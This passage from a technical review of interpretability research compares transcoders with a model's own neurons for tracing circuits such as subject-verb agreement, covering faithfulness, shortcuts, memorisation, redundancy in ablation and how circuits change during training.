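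Shortcuts also tend to raise the replacement score, because a shorter path has fewer points where influence can come from an error node. CLTs could therefore score higher than PLTs partly because they skip steps the original model takes.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a similarly trained PLT had about the same number in every layer. Lange and colleagues also compared graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 (2B). Nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, while those in the PLT graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers.

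A faithful CLT should also favour early layers to some extent, because it is supposed to merge a feature that repeats across layers into its first appearance. The Gemma comparison is also weaker because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders. Lange and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits.

The study's most specific example is the text of the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contains two important groups of late features at "or". The study reports that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lacks some abstract features that respond to varied prompts and can steer the model.

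One reader of the study's online version argued that a different internal route matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The intervention on e supports this reply, because a researcher relying on the CLT would incorrectly predict its effect even if the two networks agreed on every input.

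Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the training penalty rewards missing such features, and that more case studies were under way. A third reader had trained CLTs for Qwen3 with a penalty that summed the decoder lengths layer by layer, which removes the √2 discount. This change made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers, so fixing the penalty may require more than removing the discount.

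A CLT has less room for shortcuts in agreement across an attractor than in the toy network. A feature at "keys" can write only at "keys", so plurality still has to pass through attention to reach "cabinet". An early feature at "cabinet" also can't use information that arrives there only in a later layer. The risk of a shortcut is greater for steps at a single token, such as any processing at "keys" that turns "plural noun" into "plural subject".

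The step from "accountant" to "say *an*" is another such case. A CLT could have hidden this step by letting the "accountant" features write directly in favour of "an", but Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs, which don't allow this.

### Per-layer transcoders can memorise

PLTs can also be unfaithful within a single layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random lists recovered those neurons almost exactly.

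Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, a mechanism the original network does not have. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it uses one active feature instead of three. The shortcut appeared more strongly when either the repetition or the penalty increased.

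The difference is hardly visible in the outputs, but it is visible in the slopes. Each output of the original network depends only on its own input, whereas with the memorised feature, each of the three outputs seems to depend on all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's, the memorised feature disappeared. He describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably adds slopes that aren't worth copying.

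One reason to avoid famous examples in studies of agreement is that they may appear more often than typical sentences in a transcoder's training data. "The keys to the cabinet", for example, appears in many linguistics texts, so a feature specific to that phrase could come from the transcoder's training rather than from the model.

### Tests against a known mechanism

Researchers can also check transcoders on a task whose mechanism they already partly understand. They usually choose a numerical task rather than a grammatical one. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the second year with a number greater than 37. Earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced much of this behavior to neurons in the model's late MLP layers, which promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

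Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder for one of these layers, MLP 10, and ran it on 100 prompts, one for each starting year from 1700 to 1799. They ranked the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept only the top few, and set the rest to zero. They then did the same with the layer's neurons.

With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. That feature promoted all years about equally, so it didn't help the model choose a later one. Even the full transcoder didn't recover the original model's performance. It did give a compact approximation of the layer, in which a handful of features accounted for most of its performance.

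*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the exercise with a CLT. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 59% of the time. The researchers built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured how the features from that graph affected each possible answer for every starting year.

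They found relevant features, but the picture was messier than the one from the neurons:

- One of the strongest features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
- Another was active only when the starting year was 1711.
- A third promoted small numbers, which is often the wrong direction for this task.
- A fourth promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

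These results don't show that the CLT's account is wrong. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and combining many prompts might have removed the odd ones. Each feature was also measured alone, by adding up its decoder vectors across layers, with a technique that researchers had developed for neurons. For several features, the result didn't match the text that activated them most. Still, the CLT seems to have divided a fairly general mechanism into narrower pieces, and it might do the same with grammatical number.

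### What redundancy does to ablation tests

A feature that matters can appear useless when researchers remove only that feature. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) encountered this problem in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* when they searched for small circuits in CLTs for Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (1B). Their tasks were completing a sentence with the right name and completing a program's documentation, not agreement.

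Chen and colleagues replaced features one at a time. Thousands were active, but on average only about 185 in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect. The researchers attribute this to redundant features and to other parts of the model compensating for the loss.

Some of those features were surely irrelevant to the task, but a comparison with a gradient-based ranking suggests that others mattered. On the name task in Gemma, the top 200 features by single replacement, which should include nearly all those with any effect, gave a KL divergence of 0.76 from the original model. The top 200 by gradient gave 0.52. The gradient-based list must therefore have included features that had no measurable effect alone but improved the prediction together.

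Two invented pairs of features show how this happens. The numbers are logit differences between "are" and "is":

| Active features | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Only A | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Only B | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant pair, removing either feature lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so each looks unimportant, but removing both eliminates the preference for "are". In the complementary pair, removing either feature lowers the logit difference by 1.8. These two drops add up to 3.6, which is more than the whole effect.

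Redundancy also affects the standard circuit scores. A circuit containing only feature A of the redundant pair has an excellent faithfulness of 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, but its completeness is also 0.9, because B preserves most of the behaviour when A is removed.

Chen and colleagues measure how a pair interacts by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect:

synergy = effect of both − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

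This gives −1.6 for the redundant pair and +1.6 for the complementary one. In Llama, Chen and colleagues found a synergy of +0.156 between a feature for tokens that start with "J" and a later feature for given names. The "J" feature and a feature for the name "Jacob" had a synergy of −0.375, so they largely duplicated each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that the "Jacob" feature may be a backup that the CLT acquired in training. Redundancy in a transcoder circuit may therefore come from the transcoder as well as from the model.

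Giving extra weight to features with positive synergy helped most when the circuit had to be very small. But even their best circuits left out much of the behaviour:

| Features kept per prompt | Faithfulness, Llama 3.2 (1B) | Faithfulness, Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

These are averages for the name task. In Gemma, the standard deviation was over 0.4 at 100 and 200 features, so the average is a poor guide to the result for any one prompt.

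An agreement circuit could easily contain similar duplicates, such as one feature for plural nouns and another for nouns ending in "-s". If the model still chooses "are" after one of them is removed, it may still use that feature when both are present. Researchers would need to remove such features together as well as separately. Hanna and Ameisen removed together all the planning features they had identified for a word. This avoids the problem within that group, but any backup features that their selection rule missed could still compensate.

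## Can the model's own neurons do the same job?

A few hundred of a model's own neurons can work about as well as a circuit of SAE features on grammatical agreement. No published study seems to have compared neurons with transcoder features on the same task. Neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, so if the two performed equally well, transcoders would be worth using only if their features were easier to interpret.

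Earlier evidence favoured learned features over neurons. *RelP* found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's agreement behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues closed most of this gap in a larger model, Llama 3.1 (8B), by changing what they counted as a neuron and how they ranked neurons.

### Which numbers count as neurons

An MLP layer ends with the down-projection, a matrix that turns its neurons' activations into the layer's output vector. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons treated the entries of this output vector as the neurons. But each entry mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer.

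They instead used the activations before the down-projection. The layer has just applied its nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately, which makes training more likely to assign roles to individual numbers. No comparable operation acts on the individual entries of the output vector. With the same ranking method, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

### Ranking neurons with frozen nonlinearities

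The second change was relevance patching. Like Marks and colleagues' method, it multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two paired prompts by a slope. But it freezes the nonlinearities, so it needs one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues used the frozen model only to rank neurons and ran the ablation tests on the original model.

Llama's MLP layers need an extra rule because each neuron multiplies two numbers:

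activation = σ(g) · g · u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input, and σ(g) is a factor between 0 and 1, which relevance patching freezes. Suppose g = 4 and u = 3. Then σ(g) is almost 1, so the activation is about 12. Multiplying each number by its slope credits g and u with about 12 each, a total of about twice the activation. The rule therefore halves both credits.

On the name-completion task, *RelP* compared the rankings with the effects of swapping activations between prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. On agreement circuits made of SAE features, relevance patching was about as faithful as the ten-pass method.

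Better ranking alone doesn't explain why neurons improved, because *RelP* also used it and still found neurons much worse than features in Pythia-70M. The choice of units probably mattered more.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues used the four kinds of sentence from Marks and colleagues, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Averaged over the four tasks, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. SAE circuits needed about as many nodes, even though they could include error nodes, each of which stands for a whole vector.

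Only MLP neurons were candidates for ablation, so these scores don't measure the contribution of attention. The attention heads kept operating on whatever information reached them. The 200 neurons are therefore sufficient only with the model's attention intact, and they don't explain how the model finds the subject.

Neurons also gave small circuits when they were ranked using one prompt at a time instead of pairs. They can therefore be used in the same setting as attribution graphs, where there may be no obvious second prompt.

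The evidence on connections between neurons is weaker. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. Ranking connections by their direct effect, excluding paths through other neurons, worked best. Faithfulness passed 0.8 with about 100,000 connections, which they describe as 10% of the candidates. But they also give the maximum as 500,000, which would make it 20%. The 10% figure would be right if they had counted each pair of neurons in both directions. Either way, 100,000 connections are far too many for a person to read.

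All the agreement comparisons are between neurons and SAEs, and none include transcoders. An appendix that repeats the test on Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) also leaves out transcoders. It describes neurons as approaching SAE performance or competitive with it.

The closest comparison with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) concerns state capitals. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that match the ones Anthropic researchers found with a CLT in a different model. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the top answer for five of the six. Neurons can therefore support a similar explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the two circuits are equally small or faithful.

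### What the agreement neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues also inspected a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons in the middle layers mostly register the subject's number, at the subject and at the preposition after it. Neurons in the late layers affect the verb form at the last noun.

One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, has negative activations on English plural subjects, such as "they" and "The most common types". Arora and colleagues suggest that the layer 19 neuron may respond partly to signs that a phrase is a subject, which would make it more useful for agreement than a neuron that detects only plurals.

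The automatic descriptions of these neurons are often poor. The description of the layer 19 neuron's negative activations mentions "direct references to objects or concepts" but not plurals. The description of a layer 30 neuron mentions scholars' names, but Arora and colleagues found that the neuron responds to the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino". Two names joined by "and" take a plural verb, so this neuron may well be part of the agreement mechanism.

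### The circuit shrinks during training

Every saved version of a model includes its neurons, so researchers can follow a neuron circuit through training. With transcoders, they would have to train a new set for each version. Yao and colleagues tracked agreement in pythia-1b and in ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m, using relevance patching to rank neurons.

They scored circuits with two measures. Let G be the average logit difference on the original prompts. Then

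necessity = [G − G(circuit averaged)] / G

sufficiency = [G − G(circuit swapped)] / [G − G(other prompts)]

To measure necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with averages. To measure sufficiency, they replaced them with those from the other prompt of each pair, whose subject has the opposite number. G(other prompts) is the model's score on those other prompts for the original verb forms, so it is normally negative. A sufficiency of 100% means that replacing the circuit's activations in this way has the same effect as changing the subject.

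A faithfulness test ablates the rest of the model, while a sufficiency test leaves it processing the original subject.

Both models learned agreement within 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, or less than 2% of training. Pythia-1b was then 99.0% accurate. Its performance changed little afterwards, but the circuit kept changing. The table gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%:

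| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Most important attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

As the layer 13 head became more important, many of the same neurons began to send their information through it.

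Most of the pythia-410m runs also ended up needing far fewer neurons, and the most important head changed in six of the ten runs. Two runs had sudden training setbacks, after which the number of neurons rose again. The circuit can change even when behaviour is stable. In one of these two runs, agreement was largely unaffected, but none of the 12 neurons needed before the setback was among the 30 needed at the end.

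### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit. They combined highly ranked neurons with a few chosen by another method, then removed three of the 21 candidates. The remaining 18 neurons and the layer 13 head had these scores:

| | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 3.48 | – |
| Other prompts | −3.48 | – |
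| Circuit averaged | 0.76 | Necessity 78% |
| Circuit swapped | −2.29 | Sufficiency 83% |

For comparison, they tested the same head with all the neurons in the relevant layers at the subject and prediction positions, about 115,000 in total. This raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

The head's output has 256 dimensions, but almost all its effect on agreement comes from one of them. Swapping only that dimension gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole output. The other 255 together had a slight effect in the opposite direction.

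The ten neurons at the subject are active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular nouns and other words. This fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's conclusion that models mark only the plural. But Yao and colleagues found separate neurons, at the position where the model predicts the verb, that become active after singular subjects and promote forms such as "is". So the singular may be unmarked at the noun but still have its own neurons where the verb is predicted.

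The plural neurons don't necessarily identify subjects. Yao and colleagues tested them on single words after "The", so the result doesn't show whether they would also respond to a plural attractor.

When Yao and colleagues swapped what the head read from one position at a time, swapping at the preposition had about half as much effect as swapping at the subject. This supports the idea that a head can pick up plurality from "to" as well as from "keys".

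The circuit worked on relative clauses, unfamiliar nouns and verbs, and 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with sufficiency of 80% or more. Sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that determine the verb form may be specific to positions directly after a noun.

Yao and colleagues also excluded the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's predictions too much. They suspect that this layer first registers the noun's number. If so, their circuit shows how the model carries number to the verb, but not where the number comes from or why the head attends to the subject.

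### Sparsity and labels

On ordinary text, transcoders still have fewer active units than neurons do. Tigges and colleagues studied a Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9% but still left 320 neurons per layer. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have about a hundred active features per token.

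The gap may grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold.

Making transcoders sparse introduces reconstruction errors. A researcher studying agreement doesn't need every active neuron, so a circuit of 200 neurons can be enough.

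Researchers now disagree about whether features are easier to label than neurons. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits of one model and depend on what counts as a single job.

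Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they first detected a simple pattern and then came to detect extensions of it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 (8B) that is easier to understand from its output. It promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little in common. Labelling neurons by their output could suit agreement, where "promotes plural verbs" may be a better label than a list of the phrases that activate a neuron.

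*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks outside grammar. It found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### Fixed weights

Transcoders have a clearer advantage for anyone hoping to read a general rule from the weights. Pythia's neurons, like transcoder features, have one fixed weight for each direct connection at the same position. In Llama, a neuron has two weighted inputs, g and u. If an earlier neuron has activation a, and each unit of it adds w₁ to g and w₂ to u, its contribution under relevance patching is

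½ · a · σ(g) · (w₁ · u + w₂ · g)

This leaves out normalisation. The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, but g and u depend on the rest of the sentence. Suppose w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.2. If g = 1 and u = 2, the sum in brackets is 0.8, so the earlier neuron increases the later one's activation. If g = 4 and u = 1, the sum is −0.3, so the earlier neuron reduces the later one's activation. The same connection can therefore change sign without any change in attention.

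A direct connection between transcoder features at one position can't change sign in this way. But its weight comes from an approximation, while w₁ and w₂ come from the model itself.
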